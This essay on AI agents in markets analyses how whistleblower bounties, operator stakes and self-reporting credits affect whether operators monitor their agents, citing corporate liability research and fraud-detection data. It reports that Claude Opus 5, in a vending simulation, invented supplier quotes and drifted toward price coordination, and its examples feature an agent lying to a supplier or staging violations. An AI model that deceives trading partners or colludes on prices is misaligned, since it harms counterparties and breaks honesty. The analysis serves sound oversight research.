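# Whistleblower bounties for detecting AI agent misconduct when operators have reasons not to look

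## Why an operator with money at stake may avoid looking

A whistleblower bounty is a payment to someone who reports misconduct, made only if the report proves true. US law offers such payments for information about insider trading and fraud against the government. Bounties may also be useful for AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks with little human help, including buying, selling and negotiating. An AI agent can cheat a trading partner, but fines and prison do little to deter a program, so the penalty has to fall on whoever deployed it. One way to do this is to require a deposit from the deployer and confiscate it after misconduct. But the deployer also holds the best evidence of what its agent did, and the risk of losing the deposit gives the deployer a reason not to examine that evidence.

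Agents of this kind already trade. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of reputation in AI agent markets, treats the May 2025 launch of the x402 protocol as a first step. The protocol lets software pay for data and computing power in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines run by AI agents that choose the stock, prices and suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in an Andon Labs simulation, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes while haggling with suppliers. At one point it wrote that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar coordination anyway.

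### A purchasing agent with $1 million behind it

Suppose a kitchen equipment maker lets an AI agent buy its motors and steel from other firms, which sell through their own agents. The company is the *operator* because it deploys the agent and answers for what the agent does. Before trading starts, it deposits $1 million with the marketplace as its *stake*, which it can lose if the agent misbehaves.

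Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells a motor supplier's agent that a rival has offered the same motors for 12 percent less, and the supplier cuts its price. The supplier has only that message, which looks like ordinary bargaining, while the operator has the agent's instructions, its log, and an inbox with no rival quote in it. If somebody brings a complaint, an *adjudicator* (a court, an agency, a panel or a program) decides whether the evidence proves it. If it does, the operator loses all or part of the stake, which is called *forfeiture*, or *slashing* among blockchain developers.

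That sequence depends on somebody finding the lie. *Self-detection* means the company finds it through its own monitoring and investigation. *Third-party detection* is discovery by anyone else, including an employee of the company who acts on her own account. The *informant* is whoever makes the report, who could be the employee, an outside auditor, the supplier, or another AI agent. A *bounty* is a payment the informant receives if the report is proven, often a share of the penalty. In the United States, an informant can sometimes also bring a *qui tam suit*, a lawsuit on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The company may respond with *retaliation*, meaning dismissal, blacklisting or other harm because of the report. Some systems also require a *report deposit*, money the informant loses if the adjudicator rejects the report. An operator that comes forward itself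 may receive a *self-reporting credit*, a reduction in the penalty.

Proposals for stakes differ in what the operator puts up. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a design for controlling how much economic power AI agents get, suggests deposits of computing resources that an agent loses when it breaks a contract. It also suggests holding the agent's pay in escrow until somebody has verified the work. A violation would cost the escrowed sum plus a penalty proportional to its severity. The proposal leaves the details of enforcement to later work. *Tempting the Agent* gives an economic argument that a stake increases what can be lost through misconduct, and so makes cheating now less attractive compared with keeping a good reputation. That reasoning is sound for the agent's temptation, but the operator's decision whether to look is a separate matter, which corporate law scholars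 studied long before AI agents existed.

### Two effects that pull against each other

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines strict liability, the rule that a company pays for wrongs its employees commit on the job, however careful the company was. An operator that forfeits a stake after any proved misconduct faces the same rule, except that the money is collected up front.

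*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restated and extended the argument. It divides a company's measures against misconduct into two kinds. Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without changing the odds that the company gets caught. For example, the kitchen company might stop its agent from citing a rival's price unless a real quote is attached. Policing measures (monitoring, investigating, reporting) raise the chance that wrongdoing comes to light. A weekly review of the agent's negotiations would be one such measure. Strict liability works well for prevention because the company bears the cost of every proved wrong, knows its own business, and so picks the precautions that are worth their cost.

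With policing, the same rule has a *deterrent effect* and a *liability enhancement effect*. Monitoring deters some misconduct, which lowers the company's expected fines, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct that still happens, which raises them. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit a wrong if the company doesn't monitor, and each has a one-in-five chance of being detected, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three commit the wrong, but each has a one-in-two chance of being detected, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, and doubling the fine would strengthen that incentive by doubling the difference in expected fines.

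Evidence in the company's own files can reach outsiders in several ways. Prosecutors can subpoena it, and American companies cannot refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination. Some laws make managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations, and some pay employees who come forward. In Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, any positive risk of disclosure is enough to produce the effect, which grows stronger as the risk increases.

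### The condition for looking

A short formula puts the argument in terms of the stake. It is an illustration built on Arlen's argument, cut down to one agent, one period of trading and at most one wrong. Let m₀ be the chance of misconduct without monitoring and m₁ the chance with it. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances, without and with monitoring, that an adjudicator then finds the misconduct proved. S is the stake and c the cost of monitoring. An operator that does not look expects to lose m₀p₀S. One that looks expects to lose m₁p₁S and also pays c. An operator that cares only about money therefore looks only if

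c < S(m₀p₀ − m₁p₁).

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in any quarter, and monitoring halves this to 5 percent. Suppose monitoring also raises the chance of proof from 10 percent to 60 percent, because the company now has a reviewed log in which the false quote is marked. Then m₀p₀ is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, m₁p₁ is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and the bracket is −0.02. With $1 million at stake, the company's expected forfeiture is $10,000 a quarter without monitoring and $30,000 with it, before counting the cost of the monitoring itself. With $10 million at stake, the figures are $100,000 and $300,000. At these probabilities, the company should expect to lose money by monitoring whatever the stake, even if the monitoring is free.

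The bracket is positive, and monitoring can pay for itself, only if monitoring cuts misconduct by a larger factor than it raises the chance of proof. Here proof becomes six times as likely, so monitoring would have to prevent more than five wrongs in six. If it brought misconduct down to 1 percent, the bracket would be 0.004, and the company would pay up to $4,000 for monitoring under a $1 million stake and up to $40,000 under a $10 million one. A bigger stake would therefore encourage monitoring in this case but discourage it in the first, and the marketplace that sets the stake may not know which case applies.

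The formula leaves out two things that make the problem worse. Suppliers gain from every lie that monitoring prevents, but the company doesn't count that gain. The company also profits from the lies. If each false quote saves it $40,000 on motors, monitoring that halves the lies costs it another $2,000 a quarter in lost discounts. Arlen and Kraakman make the same point about firms that benefit from their employees' wrongdoing.

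The incentive not to look is strongest once there is something to investigate. Suppose the motor supplier complains, and the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its agent lied. Searching the logs cannot undo a past lie. If a search would raise the chance of proving a lie from 10 to 60 percent, it would add $250,000 to the expected forfeiture (a 50 percent chance of a lie, times 50 percentage points, times $1 million). The company might still search to stop the agent from lying again, an exception Arlen and Kraakman allow for. Otherwise, under plain strict liability, a company that has promised to investigate does better by breaking its promise, so the promise is not credible.

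Arlen and Kraakman say that their conclusions extend to any relationship between a principal and an agent, but their employees behave better under monitoring because they fear punishment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law and economics of agency to AI, cautions that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement have no simple counterparts for AI agents. This caution matters less here because the formula requires only that monitoring lowers m, and an operator can lower m by blocking a message, rewriting the agent's instructions or replacing the model. The argument also requires the operator to respond to money, and operators are still people and companies. The sizes of the two effects may differ from those for employees, however. A full log of an agent's messages is close to a complete record of the offence, which raises p₁. But an operator that finds a fault can correct every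 copy of the agent at once, which lowers m₁ more than talking to one dishonest buyer would.

Concern for reputation does not solve the problem, because customers who leave after a scandal punish a company only for what comes to light. Arlen and Kraakman therefore treat market penalties as another form of strict liability, with the same two effects. A rule that penalises the failure to look is more promising. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points to an existing one, negligent supervision, under which a principal can be liable if others suffer harm and it did not take reasonable care to train and supervise its agents.

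### Credit for looking and telling

In the standard remedy, which builds on that idea, Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty and a lower one for companies that monitor properly, investigate, and report what they find. In their example with five wrongs and three, the lower penalty is twice the harm, because half the wrongs escape detection. The default penalty must be at least three times the harm plus the cost of monitoring, or the company still does better by not looking. If the gap between the two penalties is wide enough, the company has its own reason to look, whatever its employees believe about its promises.

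They considered a simpler fix, barring the use of a company's own findings against it, but doubted that companies would hand over evidence of their own wrongs and trust the authorities to ignore it. A privilege that kept the findings from everyone would also shield the individual wrongdoers. In the purchasing example, a rule that barred access to the company's logs would leave the supplier with only one ordinary-looking message as evidence.

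The lower penalty for reporting cannot be zero. In a 2013 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explained that a company that paid nothing after reporting could set up its pay schemes to encourage crime, report it and keep the profits. She also opposed giving credit for a compliance programme alone, because they are easy to fake. An operator of AI agents could fake one even more easily by setting up a monitoring dashboard that nobody reads.

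We can use the numbers from the purchasing example to work out how large the credit has to be. We assume that whenever monitoring leads to proof, the company has reported the misconduct itself and gets the credit. Without monitoring, it still expects to lose $10,000 a quarter.

| Credit for self-reporting | Forfeiture after a report | Expected loss with monitoring | Most the company would pay for monitoring |
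|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |
| 50% | $500,000 | $15,000 | Nothing |
| 75% | $250,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The company would accept even free monitoring only if the credit exceeded two thirds, so a 50% credit would not be enough. A larger stake would not help either, because it raises the company's losses with and without monitoring in the same proportion.

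A company that has already found misconduct has a financial reason to report it only if reporting costs no more than silence. Arlen and Kraakman applied this test to the US Sentencing Guidelines of the 1990s, under which a large company that reported, cooperated and accepted responsibility might get only half off its fine. Such a company gains by reporting only if it would otherwise face at least a 50 percent chance of getting caught. Arlen said in the 2013 interview that outside lawyers often advise against self-reporting because they know the government is unlikely to find out. She added that prosecutors who rely on companies' investigations may spend too little on their own, which would further reduce the chance of discovery and the incentive to report.

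An uncertain credit discourages monitoring just as a small one does. If the company believes it has only a four-in-five chance of receiving the 75 percent credit, the credit is worth 60 percent to it. Its expected loss with monitoring is then $12,000, and it is better off not looking. Arlen and Kraakman also warned that under an all-or-nothing scheme, a company that expects to fail one duty, perhaps because it cannot make its employees report, may give up on the others. Where that risk is real, they preferred partial credit for each duty.

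Current US policy is more generous than the old guidelines, but still conditional. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases except certain antitrust matters. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses those terms gets 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range, which includes the two-thirds threshold in the purchasing example. In other cases, prosecutors have discretion. A company that avoids charges must still give up its gains and compensate victims, which partly addresses Arlen's worry about companies keeping their profits.

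A company may not be able to count on these terms in Manhattan. In February 2026, federal prosecutors there issued their own policy, with a conditional promise not to prosecute that could arrive within two to three weeks. The Justice Department said in March that its policy replaced all local ones. In April, the chief prosecutor in Manhattan, Jay Clayton, reportedly called accounts of the replacement "fake news"; a spokesperson described the remark as tongue-in-cheek. Lowenstein Sandler's *Fake News or Actual Clarity* (2026) concluded that it remained unclear which version would govern there. The difference matters because the Manhattan terms can reward a company for disclosing misconduct even when the government is already investigating, while the national terms require that the government did not yet know.

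*Countering Capture* (Arlen, 2022) still gives enforcement officials the task of inducing companies to detect, report and cooperate. A well-designed credit can do much of this, but it relies on the company's fear that someone else will find the misconduct first. Where that fear is weak, as it would be for a lie recorded only in the operator's logs, the credit has to be very large and very certain.

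Rewarding the operator outright does not solve this problem, because a company paid for reporting its own agents' wrongs might encourage them in order to collect, as Arlen and Kraakman warned. They suggested that well-designed bounties to individuals could make it harder for a company to withhold what it has found. But they also listed bounties as one way a company's own findings leak out and increase its liability, so a bounty can change both chances of proof in the condition for looking. Can paying employees, auditors, trading partners or other AI agents to report misconduct provide the detection that a self-reporting credit fails to get from the operator?

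## What economic theory says a bounty can do

A bounty affects the operator's decision to monitor by changing the chance that misconduct is proved. In the purchasing example, monitoring raised the kitchen company's expected forfeiture from $10,000 to $30,000 a quarter. Depending on who claims it, a bounty can leave that gap in place or make the expected forfeiture lower with monitoring than without.

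### Whose reports the bounty attracts

Two hypothetical bounties differ in who reports. An *outside bounty* draws reports from suppliers and their competitors, who can learn of a lie without the company's help. An *insider bounty* mostly draws reports from employees who know about a lie only because a reviewer flagged it in the log. Without a bounty, the chance of proof is 10 percent if the company doesn't monitor and 60 percent if it does. The outside bounty raises those chances to 60 and 80 percent, and the insider bounty raises them to 30 and 95 percent. As before, the agent has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in a quarter without monitoring and a 5 percent chance with it, and the stake is $1 million.

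| Bounty | Chance of proof without monitoring | Chance of proof with monitoring | Expected forfeiture without monitoring | Expected forfeiture with monitoring | Most the company would pay for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | $10,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |
| Outside | 60% | 80% | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Insider | 30% | 95% | $30,000 | $47,500 | Nothing |

Under the outside bounty, the bracketed term in the condition for looking becomes 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and the company would pay up to $20,000 a quarter to monitor its agent. A larger stake now raises that limit, to $200,000 for a $10 million stake. Under the insider bounty, the term is 0.03 − 0.0475 = −0.0175, so the company still loses by monitoring, and a larger stake increases the loss.

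The insider bounty also gives the company a reason to hide what it finds from its own staff. If it monitors but shares the results with only one trusted manager, the chance of proof falls back to 60 percent, and the company saves $17,500 a quarter in expected forfeiture. It could also keep shorter logs or delete them sooner. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) studies a similar response, in which employers avoid hiring people who seem likely to report them. Direct evidence of this practice is hard to find because managers have good reason to conceal it, but legal scholars have often noted that former whistleblowers struggle to get new jobs.

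The most valuable informants are therefore those whose knowledge doesn't depend on the operator's monitoring. In the motor example, the supplier has the agent's message, and the supplier's competitor knows it never made the offer. Together they can prove the lie without opening the company's log, and a bounty they could split would give them a reason to compare what they know. Competitors that exchange price information risk breaking antitrust law, so the marketplace might have to make the comparison for them. An outside auditor is independent of the operator only if she has her own source, such as the marketplace's copy of the messages. If she works from files the operator chooses to give her, a larger bounty will encourage the operator to withhold files.

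Even an insider bounty helps, because it triples the expected forfeiture of a company that doesn't monitor, which makes preventive measures more attractive. It also lowers the self-reporting credit a company needs to accept free monitoring, from two thirds of the stake to about 37 percent, provided the company always reports before its employees do. If employees often report first, the company loses the credit in those cases and needs a larger one in the rest.

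An employee who finds a problem can also tell the company instead of the authorities. Iwasaki (2025) modelled how outside rewards affect this choice and found that the likelihood of internal reporting first rises with the reward, then falls to zero. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, a short account of the same research, notes that a report to the authorities has to meet a higher standard of proof, so gathering evidence takes longer and the misconduct can continue in the meantime. An engineer who notices one invented quote could have the agent corrected that afternoon, but a large enough bounty would give her a reason to say nothing and collect ten more examples. In Iwasaki's model, the best reward balances the harm that internal reports prevent against the deterrence that outside reports provide.

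### When reporting is worth the risk

An informant who weighs up the consequences reports if

q × b × S + v > C.

Here q is the chance of receiving an award, b is the informant's share of the forfeiture, S is the stake, v is the value the informant places on personal motives such as conscience or anger, and C is the expected cost of reporting, including retaliation. With a 10 percent chance of a 20 percent share of $1 million, the expected award is $20,000. If an employee thinks there is a 30 percent chance that reporting will end a career worth $500,000 in future pay, her expected cost is $150,000, and the expected award would cover less than a seventh of that.

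Raising her share would not be enough to cover her cost. With a 10 percent chance of an award, her expected award would be only $100,000 even if she could claim the whole stake. If her chance rose to 80 percent, a 20 percent share would give her an expected award of $160,000, which would cover the cost. A marketplace that wants employees to report should therefore look first at how often good reports fail and how well it protects the people who make them.

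In *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), law professor Yehonatan Givati models the reward a government must offer to deter violations. One employer decides whether to break the law, and one employee can report the violation, suffering personal harm for doing so, or make a false report. The required reward rises with that harm. But when the harm is very great, the best policy in the model is to offer no reward and tolerate the violation, because the harm to whistleblowers would outweigh the benefit of deterrence.

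A later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017), argues that young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers about to retire, because they have more future employment to lose. It also argues that less serious violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law punishes them more lightly. In the purchasing example, if a false quote saves the company $40,000 and proof costs it the full $1 million stake, a detection rate just above 4 percent makes the lie unprofitable. If the marketplace takes only $100,000 because the offence is minor, the detection rate has to exceed 40 percent, but a 20 percent bounty falls from $200,000 to $20,000. A marketplace that scales forfeitures to severity may therefore need to pay informants a larger share for minor offences.

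If the informant is an AI agent, C is close to zero, because the agent has no career to lose and can write a report in seconds. A 1 percent share would then be enough, since at a 10 percent chance of success it is worth $1,000, far more than the computing costs. But the money goes to the agent's owner, who has other costs to consider. If the motor supplier earns $60,000 a year from the kitchen company's orders, it may instruct its agent not to file a report worth $20,000. An operator can also reconfigure or replace any of its own agents that report too much. The low cost of reporting therefore matters most when the agent's owner does no business with the operator, as may be the case for an independent monitoring firm. False reports also cost little to file, so screening matters more when the informants are AI agents.

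### When an investigation gives the informant away

An operator can retaliate only if it knows or guesses who reported. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) modelled how an authority's response can reveal this. The authority relies on a monitor to report an agent's misbehaviour, but the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor reported, so the threat keeps the monitor quiet. They concluded that an authority that responds too readily to information ends up receiving none.

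Suppose only one employee of the kitchen company has seen the false quote, and the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will report it. If the marketplace investigates only after reports, the company will be certain she reported when an investigator arrives. If the marketplace also investigates 20 percent of companies at random, the investigation might have happened without a report, and the company should put the chance that she reported at about 21 percent (0.05 divided by 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20). A company that fires her after an investigation will be wrong about four times in five. The marketplace could make it even harder to tell whether she reported by waiting a while before acting on some reports, but this would let some misconduct continue.

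This advice conflicts with Givati's. He finds that rewards have to be larger when true reports often fail, which suggests that the authority should act on as many as it can. For Chassang and Padró i Miquel, acting on every report can cause reports to stop. The models differ because Givati's employee suffers a fixed personal harm for reporting, while in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model the agent can adjust its threat against the monitor to what it learns. The authority can respond quickly when dozens of outsiders could have made the report, since the risk of identification is small. If only two engineers had access to the log, it needs random investigations to hide whether anyone reported. Paying the bounty openly as soon as the case closes would reveal that someone had.

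### Buying a witness's silence

An operator that cannot intimidate a witness may still be able to pay her to stay quiet. Suppose an employee can prove that the operator lied, and a successful report would cost the operator $1 million and earn her 20 percent of that, or $200,000. Any payment between $200,000 and $1 million would leave both of them better off than a report would. If her report has only a 10 percent chance of success, her expected reward falls to $20,000 and the operator's expected loss to $100,000, so the operator can still offer her up to five times what she would expect from the bounty.

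The price of silence rises with the number of witnesses. If six people each hold enough evidence to claim the bounty alone, the company has to pay each of them at least $200,000, because any one of them could still collect it if the others stayed silent. Silencing all six would cost $1.2 million, more than the stake. In general, the company gives up on buying silence when the number of witnesses exceeds one divided by the bounty's share. That means more than five witnesses at 20 percent and more than ten at 10 percent. A 1 percent share might satisfy an AI informant's owner, but it would require more than a hundred witnesses. AI witnesses have to be counted by independent owner, since a firm running fifty copies of a monitoring agent can sell the silence of all fifty in one deal.

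Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (2010) formalizes this argument by modeling enforcers who catch offenders for a reward but may take a bribe instead. When the reward is lower than the fine and only one enforcer has the evidence, a bribe always succeeds. When every potential enforcer has the evidence and anyone can become an enforcer, no finite number of bribes works, because there is always another enforcer to pay. Real cases lie between these extremes.

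Bribery can weaken deterrence in their model, which assumes that an offender can settle for a bribe equal to the enforcer's reward. The reward then becomes the true penalty. A company that could always buy off a single witness on those terms would treat its $1 million stake as a $200,000 one. The model also assumes that the enforcer honours the deal, perhaps to protect a reputation. This is less plausible for a one-off bribe to an employee, who could take the money and report anyway. The company would also risk a second demand and punishment for the bribe itself, which raises the expected cost of silence above $200,000.

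One way to remove the temptation is to pay the informant the whole fine, since someone entitled to the full $1 million would have no reason to accept less. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed something close to this in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). As later papers describe the scheme, private enforcers would investigate and prosecute offenders and keep the whole fine, but would pay the defendant's legal expenses if they lost.

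Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, found that even a reward equal to the whole fine may be too small. They modeled companies whose top managers are the wrongdoers and whose employees can use the internal reporting channel to ask for a bribe. The bribe is certain, while an employee who goes to the authorities risks losing the case and being punished for a false report, so the reward has to exceed the bribe by enough to make up for that risk. For example, if courts wrongly acquit a guilty company 20 percent of the time, the sanction for a failed report equals the reward, and asking for a bribe costs nothing, the reward has to exceed the fine by a third.

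Garoupa and Klerman warned against rewards of that size. If the reward exceeds the fine, an enforcer can pay someone to commit an offence, report it, and split the profit. With a reward of $1.33 million and a stake of $1 million, a dishonest operator and a friendly informant could share $330,000 every time they staged a lie. Garoupa and Klerman recommended keeping the reward at or below the fine. They also studied England between 1200 and 1900, where governments tried many forms of private enforcement, and found that bribery and staged crimes appeared where their theory predicted. AI agents would make staging easier, since one person can control both the agent that lies and the agent that reports it.

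Staging is a worse problem for a bounty scheme than bribery, because it creates violations that would not otherwise have happened. The safer response to bribery is to increase the number of independent people with evidence and to make bribes harder to arrange. Buccirossi and colleagues advised against requiring employees to report internally before they can claim a reward, because guilty managers would then learn whom to bribe. Iwasaki puts more value on internal reports because they can stop the harm early. Which view fits depends on whether the managers wanted the misconduct. A company surprised by its agent's lies may fix the agent when an engineer speaks up, but it may also try to buy her silence, because it would still forfeit the stake.

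### How much to pay people who have to search

Unlike an employee who already knows about a lie, outside auditors and monitoring firms have to spend money to find one, and a large reward may draw too many of them. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, made this objection to Becker and Stigler's scheme. Public authorities can save money by catching few offenders and setting the fine much higher than the harm to maintain deterrence. But a private enforcer who keeps the fine has a reason to spend more on enforcement when the fine is higher. If the stake is $1 million, an auditor who could claim all of it might spend $900,000 proving a lie that cost the motor supplier $40,000. Landes and Posner concluded that competitive private enforcement would always be excessive compared with the best possible public enforcement, though they acknowledged that actual public enforcement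 may fall well short of the best.

Their remedy, paying the enforcer less than the fine, makes bribery profitable again, because a violator can offer the enforcer more than the reward and still pay less than the fine. They thought the problem was milder where several enforcers could bring the same case, since bribing one wouldn't protect the violator from the rest. They also recognized that an enforcer sometimes has a "corner" on the evidence. An employee with sole access to the log is in that position.

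Another weakness they noticed in large rewards is that the offender can claim them. In their example, a thief takes $10 of property and faces a 1 percent chance of conviction and a $1,000 fine, so the expected punishment is $10. If he can see the enforcer coming, turn himself in first and collect the reward, he pays only the $10 of restitution, and his expected punishment falls to 10 cents. An operator could likewise have a friend, or an agent registered under another name, report it just before someone else does. With a 20 percent bounty, the operator would recover $200,000 of its $1 million stake. Barring operators from claiming bounties on themselves helps only if the marketplace can find out who owns the informant.

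Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that private enforcers can search too little. They have to cover their costs from fines. Where the harm is large, the best policy deters almost everyone, but that leaves few fines to collect, so private enforcers stop searching too soon. (Blockchain protocols that pay people to check for rare violations face this difficulty too.) A government can keep enforcing at a loss. Polinsky therefore found public enforcement better for sufficiently harmful conduct, even when it costs more, and showed that where private enforcement is cheaper, paying competing enforcers something other than the fine could correct the problem.

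Givati instead assumes that the employee already knows about the violation, so a reward only transfers money, while police and investigators use up real resources. When the risk of false reports is small, he finds rewards better than investigators. His argument fits the engineer who has come across an invented quote, while those of Landes and Posner and of Polinsky fit the monitoring firm that must search thousands of negotiations to find one. A single bounty rate can easily be more than the engineer needs to come forward and less than the monitoring firm's costs.

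### False reports and the report deposit

Any payment for proof also rewards convincing lies. Landes and Posner listed several ways in which someone paid per conviction might produce more of them: invent an offence, accuse the wrong person, encourage an offence that wouldn't otherwise have happened, or watch one develop and wait until it carries the full reward. They doubted that these would be common, because it generally costs more to prove a false case than a true one, entrapment is a defence in criminal law, and an enforcer who waits may lose the claim to someone else. However, they were writing about human enforcers and courts. An AI system can produce a plausible negotiation log at almost no cost, and one trading agent can send another thousands of provocative offers until the other agent breaks a rule.

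A report deposit makes weak reports expensive. Let B be the bounty and D the deposit. An informant whose report has a chance q of success gains qB on average and loses (1 − q)D, so reporting pays only if

q > D/(B + D).

With a $1,000 bounty and a $250 deposit, a report is profitable on average only if its chance of being upheld exceeds 250/1,250, or 20 percent. Buccirossi and colleagues derive the same condition for a whistleblower who receives a reward if the court convicts the company and a sanction if it doesn't. A good scheme sets this threshold above the success rate of false reports and below that of true ones. If the adjudicator upholds 80 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones, any deposit between about $111 and $4,000 works with a $1,000 bounty. A smaller deposit makes false reports profitable, and a larger one deters true ones too.

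Retaliation narrows the range. If reporting also costs the informant an amount P whatever the verdict, the threshold rises to (D + P)/(B + D). With P at $500 and the $250 deposit, an informant needs a 60 percent chance of success rather than 20 percent. At an 80 percent success rate, truthful informants would refuse to pay a deposit of $1,500 or more. If P reached $800, they wouldn't report even without a deposit, and only a larger bounty or better protection could change that.

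A bounty deters misconduct less when false reports often succeed, because an operator that stays honest may still lose its stake. Suppose informants file reports whether or not the operator misbehaves, and the adjudicator upholds 80 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones. Misbehaving then raises the operator's chance of forfeiting a $1 million stake by 70 percentage points, an expected loss of $700,000. If 40 percent of false reports succeeded, the expected loss from misbehaving would be only $400,000. Givati found that a moderate risk of false reports calls for a larger reward, because raising the reward increases true reports faster than false ones, but that a high enough risk calls for no reward. Buccirossi and colleagues put more weight on sanctions and on the accuracy of courts. A stricter standard of proof blocks false reports but also defeats some true ones, while better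 accuracy reduces both errors. Improving accuracy was the only change in their model that always helped, and they concluded that countries with unreliable courts shouldn't introduce rewards.

Deposits most hurt informants who are truthful but poor. Someone with a 60 percent chance of success gains $500 on average by putting up $250 for a $1,000 bounty, but if she has only $200, she cannot report at all. If she has $300, she faces a 40 percent chance of losing nearly everything she owns, and she may sensibly refuse. Larger bounties make this worse because they require larger deposits. If the bounty is 20 percent of $1 million, or $200,000, deterring informants with less than a 20 percent chance of success requires a $50,000 deposit, which a company could raise easily but few junior employees could.

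Buccirossi and colleagues noted that informants' limited wealth caps any financial penalty, and called for criminal sanctions against those who file fraudulent reports. They also modelled a second trial, in which a whistleblower whose case has failed pays a penalty only if a court finds that she fabricated the evidence. A marketplace could likewise return the deposit after a failed report unless it finds fabrication. Suppose it wrongly finds fabrication in 10 percent of honest reports that fail and correctly finds it in 70 percent of dishonest ones. A truthful informant's expected loss from the $250 deposit would fall from $100 to $10. A liar with a 10 percent chance of success would still lose money on average, since she would expect to forfeit about $158 of her deposit and collect $100 in bounty.

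The threat of prison can deter false reports from an employee who has no savings for a deposit, but it cannot directly deter an AI informant. A deposit from the AI's owner is therefore more important, and the owner can usually afford one. A marketplace could waive deposits for named employees who report under penalty of perjury and require deposits from firms that use AI to file reports.

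## Who uncovered known corporate frauds

A bounty is most useful when it reaches people who can learn of misconduct without the operator's help. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who has done so in practice by tracing how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Apart from the companies themselves, no other group revealed more than employees, although most employees who spoke up had little to gain from it. The detailed figures below come from the paper's October 2009 manuscript.

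### Choosing the cases and naming the informant

Dyck and colleagues started from securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company for misleading them. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so a large fraud rarely surfaces without one, and the greater risk is including weak suits. Of 2,171 suits, 501 concerned US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers dropped those that judges dismissed, those that settled for under $3 million, and some special types, such as suits over how banks allocated shares in public offerings. They then removed 14 of the remaining 230 because the company could not have known that its optimistic forecasts would fail. The other 216 all settled without a verdict, so some may involve negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

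For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles, looking for whoever first set the scandal in motion. A law student and at least one of the three researchers judged each case separately, and the researchers judged every case again a year later. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower, because her disclosures came after the story had started. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently. The researchers may also have undercounted employees, since an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist. Two checks support their judgments. Share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the revelations they picked, and the results barely changed when they kept only the 112 clearest cases.

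Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, seldom announce what they find, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company were unusually high in the three months before the news broke. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22.

Third parties, including employees acting on their own, revealed 152 of the 216 frauds. The companies themselves revealed the other 64, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. This fits the theory that a company has little reason to disclose a fraud while the people responsible are still in charge and can keep it quiet.

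| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
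| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The earlier 2007 working paper version reported somewhat higher shares for employees (19 percent), industry regulators (16 percent), auditors (14 percent) and the media (14 percent), and 6 percent for the SEC. It covered 230 cases, the number left before the last filter, according to NBER's digest of it, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007). In both versions, employees have the largest share among these five groups and the SEC has the smallest.

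### Knowing and wanting to tell

Short sellers had a strong reason to expose fraud, while employees mostly had reasons to keep quiet. In 14 of the 17 employee cases with a named informant, the informant lost their job, left under pressure or lost responsibilities. In another ten cases the informant stayed anonymous. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lived in five towns over the next ten years. Employees still revealed 26 frauds and short sellers 22, and the short sellers' count would have been only 5 without the generous rule for crediting them.

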